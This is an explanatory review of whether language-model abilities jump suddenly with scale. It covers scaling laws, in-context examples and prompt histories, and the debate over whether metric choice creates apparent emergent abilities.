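# Emergent capabilities when context, examples and instructions are scaled: what is known and what is not

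## What is being scaled, and what would count as a jump

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. As developers have built larger models and trained them on more text, performance has risen steadily on most measures. But a few abilities, such as three-digit addition, seemed to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. One can also ask whether abilities emerge when the model stays the same but receives a longer document, more worked examples or more instructions.

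Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, used a program to search for good instructions. One model wrote short instructions for solving school mathematics problems, such as "Let's solve the problem." A second model tried each instruction on a sample of problems, and the share of right answers became the instruction's score. The program then put old instructions and their scores into the first model's prompt and asked for new ones that would score higher. The first model wrote eight new instructions at each step, or up to 1,600 over 200 steps, but each prompt held only the best 20 because the model could take in a limited amount of text.

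Suppose the prompt held all 1,600 attempts instead of the best 20. The new instructions might get a little better with every hundred attempts added. They might not change at all, since the other 1,580 did worse. Or, past some number, the model might start doing something it never did with 20, such as working out which features of the wording raise the score and building an instruction around them.

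### Tokens, weights and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which range from a single character to a whole word. As a rule of thumb, a token is about four characters of English, and one or two sentences are about 30 tokens, according to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*. The model uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to each possible next token.

Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the program. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion of them. During training, developers run the model on a huge body of text, compare each prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjust the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Pre-training is the long first round of this process, on general text. A user's prompt changes the model's input but not its weights.

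Pre-training loss measures how far off a model's predictions are. For a single token, it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 2.30 if p was 10%, 0.69 if p was 50%, and zero if p was 100%. A model's loss is the average over many tokens.

A scaling law is a formula that links such a loss to the amount of something scaled. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, where data was plentiful, the loss L followed the number of parameters N closely:

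L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

This is a power law, so multiplying N by a given factor always multiplies L by a corresponding factor, whatever the starting value of N. The formula gives a loss of 2.38 with one billion parameters, 1.99 with ten billion, and 1.67 with a hundred billion (the last two sizes are beyond the models in that experiment). Each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by 16%, and each doubling lowers it by about 5%. Halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times as large. Across the three sizes above, the geometric mean of the probability that the model gives to the right token rises from about 9% to 14% to 19%.

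A common variant adds a floor below which the loss cannot go: L = L∞ + A/N^α, with A and α estimated from the data. On logarithmic axes, the part of the loss above the floor is close to a straight line. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, presents the law as a local empirical model because different ranges can have different slopes. Still, the formula has no threshold, which is why a sudden change in a particular ability came as a surprise.

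### What a prompt can hold

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once. It usually has to hold both the prompt and the answer. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's Claude documentation, likens it to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the text the model was trained on. GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens. GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the prompt can take up to 922,000, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

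At 30 tokens apiece, the 1,600 instructions come to 48,000 tokens, more than twenty times GPT-3's whole window. At 100 tokens apiece, which allows for longer instructions and their scores, they come to 160,000, about a sixth of what GPT-6 Astra accepts as a prompt. So the length limit no longer forces designers to keep only the best 20 in the prompt, though some still limit the number. *Privacy-Preserving Prompted Policy Search for Robotic Control* (2026) describes a system that stores every candidate it has tried but puts only the K with the highest rewards into each prompt. If a candidate consists of D numbers, the history in the prompt never exceeds K × D numbers, whereas a complete history would grow with every candidate.

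Scaling context can mean giving a model a larger window or filling more of the window it has. In the models of Kaplan and colleagues, a longer window required extra parameters to encode token positions and training on longer stretches of text. Comparing two models with different windows therefore does not hold the model fixed. A cleaner experiment takes one model and varies the filled context, the part of the window in use.

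GPT-3 made it widely known that material in the prompt can improve a model's answers. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put solved examples of a task before a new question and had the model continue the text. They typically used 10 to 100 examples, since no more would fit. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no example, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as fit in the context window. The paper calls this kind of improvement, which involves no change to the weights, in-context learning. The older method, fine-tuning, continues training the model on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

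Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one from its training. They also found that the gap between performance with and without examples often grew with model size, so a flat curve from a small model may be weak evidence about a large one.

A solved example in a prompt is often called a shot. Many-shot prompting typically uses hundreds or thousands of shots, according to *AdapShot* (2026), which presents a method for choosing the number.

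### Three meanings of "number of instructions"

Claims about "more instructions" are easy to misread, because the phrase covers three unrelated quantities.

Training instructions are the distinct instructions in a model's training data. Developers phrase many tasks as instructions, pair each with its correct response, and fine-tune the model on the mixture, hoping it will then respond properly to instructions for tasks it wasn't trained on. Training on more instructions produces a different set of weights.

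Simultaneous instructions are instructions in one prompt that a single answer must follow together, such as to write under 200 words, mention the price, avoid the word "cheap" and end with a question. Each added instruction makes the task harder, because it is another requirement to meet and isn't meant to help the model follow the others.

The 1,600 instructions are records of earlier attempts, so they serve more like data points than commands. The optimiser (the model that writes the candidates) is not supposed to carry out any of them, and Yang and colleagues prompt it to write a text different from all those listed.

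The table sets these beside the other quantities that researchers scale.

| Quantity | What grows | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Number of parameters | Weights | 125 million to 175 billion in the GPT-3 family (Brown and colleagues) |
| Training data | Tokens of training text | Weights | 22 million to 23 billion tokens (Kaplan and colleagues) |
| Training instructions | Distinct instructions in the training data | Weights | Fine-tuning on a mixture of tasks phrased as instructions (Wei and colleagues) |
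| Context length | Tokens of filled context | Input only | Up to 922,000 tokens of prompt for GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) |
| In-context examples | Solved cases in the prompt | Input only | 10 to 100 for GPT-3 (Brown and colleagues); hundreds to thousands in many-shot prompts (*AdapShot*) |
| Simultaneous instructions | Rules that one answer must obey | Input only | Four rules for one advertisement |
| Past instructions | Earlier candidates, usually with scores | Input only | The best 20 of up to 1,600 (Yang and colleagues) |

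The last four rows overlap because examples, rules and past attempts all take up tokens. An experimenter who adds 500 past instructions also adds perhaps 15,000 tokens of context. Any effect could come from the content or from the length.

### What a jump would look like

A jump is a rise in measured performance much steeper than the trend before it, whatever the cause. This differs from emergence, which Wei and colleagues define by comparing smaller models with larger ones. Taken literally, their definition cannot apply to a single model. The nearest counterpart would be an ability that is absent with a shorter context, present with a longer one, and not predictable from the results at shorter lengths.

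In a hypothetical experiment, an optimiser writes new instructions with 20, 40, 80, 160, 320, 640 and then 1,280 past instructions in its prompt, and the score of the best new instruction is recorded each time. If the score starts at 80% and rises one point with every doubling, it reaches 86% through a gradual gain. If it stays at 80% up to 320 past instructions and is 86% at both 640 and 1,280, that is a jump. An experiment that tested only 20 and 1,280 would find a six-point improvement in both cases, so it could not distinguish a jump from a gradual gain.

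The choice of axis can mislead too. A score that rises by one point with each doubling forms a straight line when the horizontal axis is logarithmic. On a linear axis, the same results rise steeply at first and then flatten, which looks like an early jump followed by a plateau.

A jump can also come from which items go into the prompt. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Few to Many* that different combinations of the same number of examples can produce very different accuracy on the same task. If one especially useful record enters the prompt only when the number of records reaches 640, the curve will rise there because of that record rather than the quantity. Repeating the experiment with different selections and orders would expose this, as would giving the optimiser that one record alongside the original 20.

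### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting a jump from a longer history usually goes by analogy with larger models. Written out, it needs five premises.

1. Larger models and larger training sets have shown jumps.
2. Those jumps are not products of the way researchers score the answers.
3. Adding context to a fixed model is scaling in the relevant sense.
4. An optimiser can use the added history.
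5. The added history holds information that the shorter one lacked.

If all five hold, an optimiser that goes from 20 past attempts to 1,600 might also show a jump. The conclusion can't be stronger than that, because even a sound analogy doesn't establish at what length the jump would occur, or whether 1,600 attempts is anywhere near it.

Only the last two premises are needed for the longer history to help at all: the history must contain something useful, and the optimiser must be able to use it. The first three concern the shape of the improvement. A longer history could therefore bring steady gains even if every claim of emergence in larger models were false, and the truth of those claims would not guarantee any gain.

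A score that gives credit only for completely correct answers can hide steady progress until the very end, a possibility that Wei and colleagues raise themselves. If this explains the jumps in larger models, it could also explain a jump in an optimiser's results.

The third premise relies most on the analogy. In its favour, Kaplan and colleagues found that in a model of fixed size, the loss on a token falls as a power law in the token's position, and so with the amount of text before it. More context and more parameters thus have similar-looking effects on loss, at least over the 1,024 tokens of their windows. However, a prompt adds no weights. If some abilities need more computation than a model can carry out in one pass with its existing weights, a longer prompt may not supply it. And if examples mostly help a model recognise tasks it already knows, the benefit should run out once it has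 recognised the task.

*Visible but Not Avoided* (Chen, Chen and Vong, 2026) uses the term "shown-history premise" for the expectation behind the fourth. Most systems of this kind include the earlier attempts in the prompt and rely on the model to act on them, for instance by not repeating proposals that have already failed. Older search algorithms instead kept a list of forbidden moves, which the program enforced.

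The fifth premise is not trivial, even though 1,600 records hold more information than 20, because the 20 are not a random sample. Wan and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a longer list of solved examples might help. It may bring more knowledge into the prompt, or it may only raise the odds of including a few very good examples. When past instructions are ranked by score, the short list already has the highest scorers, so anything the remaining 1,580 add has to come from the failures or from the contrast between failures and successes. The short list gives the optimiser little of either.

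## Emergent abilities in larger models: definitions and evidence

The analogy with larger models depends on the claim that those models have shown jumps in ability. Wei and colleagues did much to spread that claim, but their definition doesn't require a jump. They call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models".

### Absent, present and unpredicted

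In practice, "not present" means a score no better than guessing, which is 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options and close to zero on addition, where a random guess is rarely right. "Present" means a score well above guessing, though the score may still be poor.

Wei and colleagues measure a model's size by its number of parameters and by its training compute, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations, or single additions or multiplications). These measures can give different results. For example, Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of an earlier model, Gopher, but took about as much compute to train.

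Being unpredictable by extrapolation from smaller models is a separate condition, although Wei and colleagues present it as a consequence of the other two. A score can stay at chance in every small model while another measurement of the same models improves steadily, and a forecaster might use that measurement to predict the ability.

Three-digit addition roughly meets all three conditions. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports an accuracy of 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. Between the two smaller models, accuracy rose by about six points per doubling of size. At that rate, it would reach only about 32% at 175 billion parameters.

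### Sharp rises, loss thresholds and phase transitions

Many researchers include suddenness in their definition of emergence. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) note that most of the roughly 100 papers surveyed by Berti and colleagues equate emergence with a discontinuous appearance of abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, still defines emergent abilities as ones that appear suddenly, but notes that the suddenness is contested.

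The addition results don't establish a sharp rise, because they include no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. Accuracy could have jumped at 100 billion or risen steadily between the two sizes. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, raise the same objection to the evidence for emergent abilities in general, and expect that intermediate sizes would show a smooth transition.

Performance can also rise sharply with no change in model size. Berti and colleagues report that Elhady and colleagues (2025) continued training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to adapt it to Basque. They trained one version on Basque text alone and another on Basque mixed with 20% English. On multiple-choice tests, the version with English gained eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the Basque-only version never improved sharply. Because both versions have the same number of parameters,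 this gain is not an emergent ability in the sense of Wei and colleagues.

The same experiment is a problem for defining emergence by a threshold in pre-training loss. Under that definition, which follows work by Du and colleagues (2024), models of any size lack an ability until their loss falls below some value. The two Basque models predicted unseen Basque text almost equally well, yet their test scores differed by up to seven points. No threshold in that loss could separate them, though a threshold in a loss measured on a wider mix of text might.

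Wei and colleagues also call emergence a phase transition, a term with a stricter meaning in physics. A physicist varies a control parameter, such as temperature, and measures an order parameter that describes the state of the whole system, such as the magnetisation of a piece of iron. In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps at a critical temperature. In a second-order transition, it grows smoothly from zero rather than jumping, with diverging fluctuations, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) sets out.

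Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, found a phase transition in a single model of 160 million parameters. They varied its sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next token is. At low temperatures the model repeated itself, and at high ones it produced gibberish. They also added up the correlations between the positions of proper nouns across a whole text. Below a temperature of about 1, this total grew in proportion to the length of the text, while above it the total levelled off. This phase transition is not an example of emergence, because the model stayed the same size and gained no ability.

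Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, claim that a phase transition also occurs in model size, at about 7 billion parameters. A single critical size is hard to reconcile with the cases that Wei and colleagues collected, in which abilities emerge at sizes from 40 million to 540 billion parameters.

### The evidence of 2022

Wei and colleagues drew on existing tests of models from 2020 to 2022. Most of the tests below put a few solved examples in the prompt. The table gives the smallest model in each family that scored above chance.

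| Task | Model | Training compute (FLOPs) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying toxic comments | Gopher | 1.3 × 10²² | 7.1 billion |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| Mapping concepts such as compass directions onto a grid described in text | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
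| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects (average) | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
| Word in Context, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

Whether an ability is "absent in smaller models, present in larger ones" has to be judged within one family of models, because the size at which it appears differs between families. On a test of basic arithmetic, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters, but LaMDA, a Google model, needed 68 billion and about five times the compute. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, PaLM scored above chance with 62 billion parameters, while the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models, both more than twice that size, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have had better training data,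 with more code and more languages, and a better way of splitting numbers into digits.

The Word in Context benchmark shows how a flat scaling curve can mislead. Given one example, GPT-3 stayed at chance even at its largest size. Brown and colleagues suspected this was because GPT-3 reads text only from left to right, and proposed training a similarly large model that reads in both directions. But PaLM, which also reads only from left to right, rose above chance somewhere between 62 and 540 billion parameters.

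Some prompting and training methods also helped only larger models, and Wei and colleagues count these as emergent too. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples include worked steps, and the model writes out its own steps before answering. On mathematical word problems, this beat ordinary prompting in LaMDA only at 68 billion parameters or more. Adding an explanation after each example's answer helped Gopher only at 280 billion. Fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions harmed the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer but helped at 68 billion.

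Some thresholds were much lower. Training LaMDA to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" improved eight-digit addition in models with as few as 40 million parameters. Berti and colleagues list scratchpads among methods that need over 100 billion parameters, which doesn't match the original figure. Better training also lowered some thresholds. For example, human raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of much larger models.

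As with GPT-3's solved examples, a test on a small model alone would have missed the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting and of explanations.

### What later studies found

Wei and colleagues listed 137 emergent abilities. Researchers have since disputed how suddenly these abilities appeared, partly because the scoring may create the jumps and partly because each curve is based on so few models.

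Two training runs with the same model size and data can end differently because they start from different random weights. Berti and colleagues report that Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this effect by training 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition. Near the size at which the ability appeared, the runs split into failures and successes, with few in between, and the share of successes rose smoothly with size.

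Suppose a failed run scores 5%, a successful one scores 90%, and the chance of success rises from 10% to 90% over five model sizes. The average score then climbs steadily from 13.5% to 81.5%. A laboratory that does only one run per size will get either 5% or 90% each time, so it may well report a sudden jump. Each result is real, but the model size at which the jump appears depends partly on chance.

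Sun and Wang (2025), also covered in the survey, analysed two sets of public test results, with 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. They found no sharp transition on any of the twelve benchmarks; scores changed gradually with model size and sometimes fell. This is good evidence that models in general don't acquire an ability at a common size. It is weaker evidence against jumps within model families, because many jumps at different sizes in different families can average out to a gradual trend.

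Overall scores can also stay flat as models grow because scores on easy and hard questions move in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024) sorted MMLU questions into ten levels of difficulty and found that, as models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, dipped and rose again. The opposing trends roughly cancelled out until both turned upwards, and then the overall score climbed quickly.

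Gu and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism for jumps that do occur. They trained models on web text mixed with a small share of invented biographies. Below a critical model size, or a critical share of biographies, the models memorised almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. A model has limited capacity, and training allocates it wherever it lowers the loss most, so the model doesn't store rare facts until it is large enough to have capacity left over. If this explains a jump, that jump doesn't support the analogy with longer prompts, because the mechanism concerns what training stores in the weights.

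Krakauer and colleagues argue that a performance curve of any shape is not enough to show emergence. In complexity science, a property is emergent if the system reorganises so that a simpler description predicts its behaviour, as pressure and volume describe a gas without reference to single molecules. The change need not be abrupt. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and find that most of the 137 abilities have not been tested against it. In one of the few positive results, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a three-stage mechanism for abstract rules in models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, but no robust version of its first stage in GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion.

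### Are the abilities just in-context learning?

The prompts in those tests contained solved examples, so a high score could reflect skill at the task or skill at using the examples. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". A model answers 12 instead of 11 because both sums in the examples are one too high.

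Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024), in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?*, tried to separate emergent abilities from in-context learning. According to Berti and colleagues, they tested four families of models (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks and examined the effects of examples, instruction tuning and chain-of-thought prompting separately. Without examples, the models did only marginally better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which tests memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests linguistic form. Lu and colleagues concluded that the supposedly emergent reasoning depends on in-context learning.

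Instruction-tuned models complicate this, since they can solve many tasks without examples. Lu and colleagues suggest that tuning lets a model get from the instruction what an untuned model gets from examples. Three members of that team, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), tested the idea further in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*. They instruction-tuned 90 models and compared their scores without examples to those of the untuned originals with examples. The two sets of scores were significantly correlated. On the BIG-Bench tasks, the tuned models solved nothing that the originals couldn't solve with examples.

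The correlation alone is weak evidence, because hard tasks are hard for both kinds of model. The matching limits are better evidence, but they come from six BIG-Bench tasks and models of at most 13 billion parameters. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also can't rule out that some test questions were in the pre-training data.

The Basque experiment gives the argument some independent support. Elhady and colleagues also tested in-context learning directly, with symbolic puzzles such as finding the largest number in a list, where the model had to infer the task from examples. The Basque-only version lost nearly all of this ability within 2,000 steps. The version that later improved on the other tests kept over 94% of it. However, its weights had changed far less, so it may have kept other useful things too.

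Berti and colleagues question the relevance of the findings given newer models, citing OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on doctoral-level science questions. *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), the University of Bath's press release about the study, called it highly unlikely that such models would gain complex reasoning skills. The experiments never supported that forecast, and the objection is a fair reply to it. But o3's score doesn't refute the narrower claim about the older models, because o3 was trained extensively after pre-training.

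The narrower claim also has a problem. An untuned model only continues text, so when it fails without examples, it may have the ability but no indication that an answer is wanted. Lu and colleagues may also have reduced many emergent abilities to one, the ability to use examples. If larger models are better at that, the improvement still needs an explanation.

If they are right, part of the apparent effect of size comes from larger models using the prompt better. Suppose a small model scores 25% without examples and 26% with five, while a large one scores 28% and 60%. The large model leads by three points without examples and by 34 with them. The additional 31 points come from the combination of size and examples.

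This makes the analogy with longer prompts more plausible in one respect, because it traces some jumps to the model's use of context. But this comparison changes the model and keeps the number of examples at five. When an optimiser works from a growing history, the model's skill at using context is fixed and only the amount of context increases.

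## Whether the jumps come from the way ability is scored

The analogy with longer prompts holds only if the jumps in larger models are more than products of scoring. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that scoring alone produces some of the best-known jumps. They define an emergent ability as a sharp and unpredictable change in a model family's results on a task, so their definition includes suddenness, which Wei and colleagues left out of theirs.

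### How steady progress can produce a sudden score

The argument has four steps.

1. As models grow, the average loss per token falls smoothly, as scaling laws describe.
2. The probability of getting a token right is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too.
3. Many tests give credit only if every token of the answer is right, or only if the right option comes out on top.
4. Researchers usually test a handful of model sizes on a limited number of questions.

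If all four hold, a score can sit near zero and then climb steeply even though the models improved gradually throughout.

Suppose an answer has L tokens (L no longer stands for loss here), and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is p multiplied by itself L times:

all-or-nothing score ≈ p^L

A score that counts errors behaves differently. Token edit distance is the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. Leaving aside answers of the wrong length, it averages about L × (1 − p). For an answer of ten tokens:

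| Chance that each token is right (p) | Chance that the whole answer is right (p¹⁰) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.1 |

Suppose a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, and the answer counts only if all ten are right. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the average number of wrong tokens from five to three, but raises the score by less than three percentage points. Raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 cuts the average from three to one and raises the score by 32 points. On a test of 100 questions, the model with p = 0.5 would probably score zero and appear to lack the ability.

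Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token follows a power law, (c/N)^a, where N is the number of parameters. The score on an answer of L tokens is then exp(−L × (c/N)^a). With a longer answer, the score rises at a larger model size, but no more steeply on a logarithmic size axis. Whatever L is, the loss per token has to fall about 22-fold for the score to go from 10% to 90%. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found for general text, 0.076, that would take more than 10¹⁷ times as many parameters. So the scoring explanation works only if the loss on a task's answers falls far faster than the loss on text in general.

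GPT-3's results on three-digit addition suggest that a jump in accuracy can be forecast from smaller models. Suppose −ln(accuracy) is a power law in model size, N. Fitting it to the two smaller models, which scored 1% and 8%, gives an exponent of about 0.8 and a forecast of roughly 72% for the largest, which scored 80%. Assuming a fixed gain in accuracy per doubling of N gives only 32%. Two points are too few to test the power law, and the rounding of the 1% score alone could put the forecast anywhere between 63% and 81%. Still, this well-known jump looks much less surprising when measured by −ln(accuracy).

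Multiple-choice tests need a separate explanation, because the answer may be a single token. They usually give a point if the right option has the highest probability. On one question, the right option might rise from 27% to 31% while the most likely wrong option falls from 30% to 28%, which would raise the score from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the general case as a hidden quantity that rises steadily with scale and a score that records only whether it has passed a threshold. But averaging over thousands of questions should smooth out these steps, unless many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size.

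### Where the independence assumption fails

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent, but say that treating them as independent still reproduces the shape of the published curves.

Part of the problem disappears if p means the chance that a token is right given that all the earlier ones were. The product of these chances is exactly the probability of sampling the whole correct answer, with no assumption of independence. One error often leads to others, as when a mistake about a carry spoils several digits, but when only an exact match counts, the first wrong token already makes the whole answer wrong. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes the same observation formally. The later errors do change the edit distance, so that measure depends more on how mistakes spread.

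The larger problem is the assumption that p, the chance that a token is right, is the same for every token and every question. If each token in a ten-token answer is right 90% of the time, the score is 35%. If eight of the tokens are always right and the other two are right half the time, the average is still 90% but the score is 25%. If every token is always right on half the questions and right 80% of the time on the other half, the average is again 90% but the score is 55%.

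*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors in real text are concentrated in a few key tokens, where the model makes a real choice, while grammar and context nearly determine the rest. With a constant 1% error rate per token, a 100-token answer would be right only 37% of the time and multi-page answers would almost never be coherent, yet current models routinely write coherent ones. If an answer has n tokens, k of them key, its chance of being right is about (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k), where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key and other tokens. When e_non is close to zero, this chance depends mostly on k rather than n. A 500-token solution with five key tokens then behaves more like a five-token answer than a 500-token one.

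### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first rescored arithmetic by the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, which had 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two solved examples followed by a new problem, either multiplying two two-digit numbers or adding two four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, performance rose sharply under all-or-nothing scoring, but the same outputs showed gradual improvement when scored by token edit distance. With more test questions, all four models were above chance even under all-or-nothing scoring, and their accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

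Both curves are based on the same model outputs, so the difference between them comes from the scoring. But four model sizes, with the largest 26 times the size of the next, are too few to show that any curve is smooth.

Schaeffer and colleagues next surveyed BIG-Bench, the source of many of the claimed abilities. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence, and more than 92% of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent by hand appeared under just two, exact match with a target text and the multiple-choice score described above. Schaeffer and colleagues then took tasks on which the LaMDA models showed a jump in the multiple-choice score, and found that the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true.

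If most tasks use those two metrics, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause, so the 92% figure is limited evidence that the metrics produce the jumps. The automatic measure of emergence can also miss a large jump, because it divides the total gain by the size of a typical step between neighbouring models. Berti and colleagues give an example in which four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total gain is 85 points and the typical step is 10, so the measure comes to 8.5, which is below the cut-off for emergence despite the 70-point jump at the end.

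Schaeffer and colleagues add that with so many combinations of task, metric and model family, a few will show a jump by chance. They put the number at about a million, although their own figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and ten families) multiply to 88,000, which is still large enough for their argument to hold.

In their last test, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no reports of abrupt changes. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of photographs with an error below a fixed cut-off, the curve stayed flat and then rose sharply. They also trained networks to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy rose steadily with network size, but the rise became abrupt when they gave credit only for getting several characters in a row right. These experiments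 prove that a metric can create a jump by itself, but they don't show how many of the jumps in language models arose that way.

The paper says it does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. In the caption that sums up the argument, the preprint concludes that emergent abilities "are created by the researcher's choice of metrics". The final version concludes only that this choice can explain them, although the caption's heading still makes the stronger claim. Schaeffer went further in an article by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, which quotes him as saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." The experiments support the more cautious claim that the choice of metric can explain emergent abilities.

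### Tipping points that survive a change of metric

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report jumps that remain under a continuous score, which suggests that scoring doesn't explain every jump. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them on 12 sets of questions about every 43 billion tokens. They plotted the scores against pre-training loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer did as well as a large one with the same loss.

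On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved from the start. The other four were two sets of school and professional exams (MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval) and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. To check whether the metric was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored the two exams by the probability given to the right answer and by the Brier score, and the tipping point remained in each case.

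The Brier score can improve without any gain in knowledge. Take an exam with four options, each equally often correct. A model that always gives A 100% has a Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), while one that gives every option 25% has a score of 0.75. Neither score requires any knowledge of the questions, so Du and colleagues count only results below 0.75 as progress. Their models did not get below 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

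They apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA result. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options, which is a guess from the published plot, a guesser would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks shown, and only the largest LaMDA model does better than guessing. In that case, the smooth curves show models getting better at assigning probabilities to the options, but the ability itself still appears only at the largest size.

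Du and colleagues used continuous scores only on the two exams, so all-or-nothing scoring could still explain the threshold in the word problems. At their tipping points, performance starts to rise gradually from a flat line rather than jumping. Multiple-choice exams also test whether a model can match an answer to its letter, so the threshold on the exams might be the point at which the models learned the format. However, scores on RACE, a reading test with a very similar format, improved from the beginning, which counts against this explanation.

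On some BIG-Bench tasks, too, the jump remains after rescoring. Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper, replied to the critics in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He shows that on one task, transcribing text into the phonetic alphabet, the loss on the right answer has a large kink, and several partial-credit scores rise sharply at the same model size. Berti and colleagues list this task, modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and translation from French as cases where changing the metric doesn't produce a predictable curve.

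### Which score matters

In the main reply, Wei accepts that the curves are smooth but argues that they don't settle much. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but it is still wrong, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. For example, if edit distance is used, each digit is a token and the right answer is 5,000, then 4,999 has four errors while 9,000 has one.

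*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, compares the dispute to learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height an athlete can jump grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost 100% in a short time. Both measurements are correct, and which one matters depends on whether the task has a threshold for success. Many real tasks do, because a chain of reasoning fails if any step does, and a program with one wrong line may not run at all.

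*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that choosing a metric is partly choosing what counts as mastering the task. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this when they write that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences. They add that they know of no study of whether human judgement has such thresholds.

A sudden jump in score still doesn't show that the model changed suddenly, but the jump can matter in practice either way. If a typical problem in Yang and colleagues' experiment had five steps, and better instructions raised the reliability of each step from 80% to 90%, the share of right answers would rise from 33% to 59%. Those 26 points would help a user even if the underlying ability improved gradually, but a researcher would be mistaken to take them as a sign that the optimiser had acquired a new skill.

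### Smooth in hindsight

Jumps attracted attention partly because nobody predicted them, and finding a smooth metric afterwards doesn't change that. The addition forecast above used a formula that Schaeffer and colleagues published three years after GPT-3. Anyone using it in 2020 would also have needed to know that addition follows a much steeper power law than general text.

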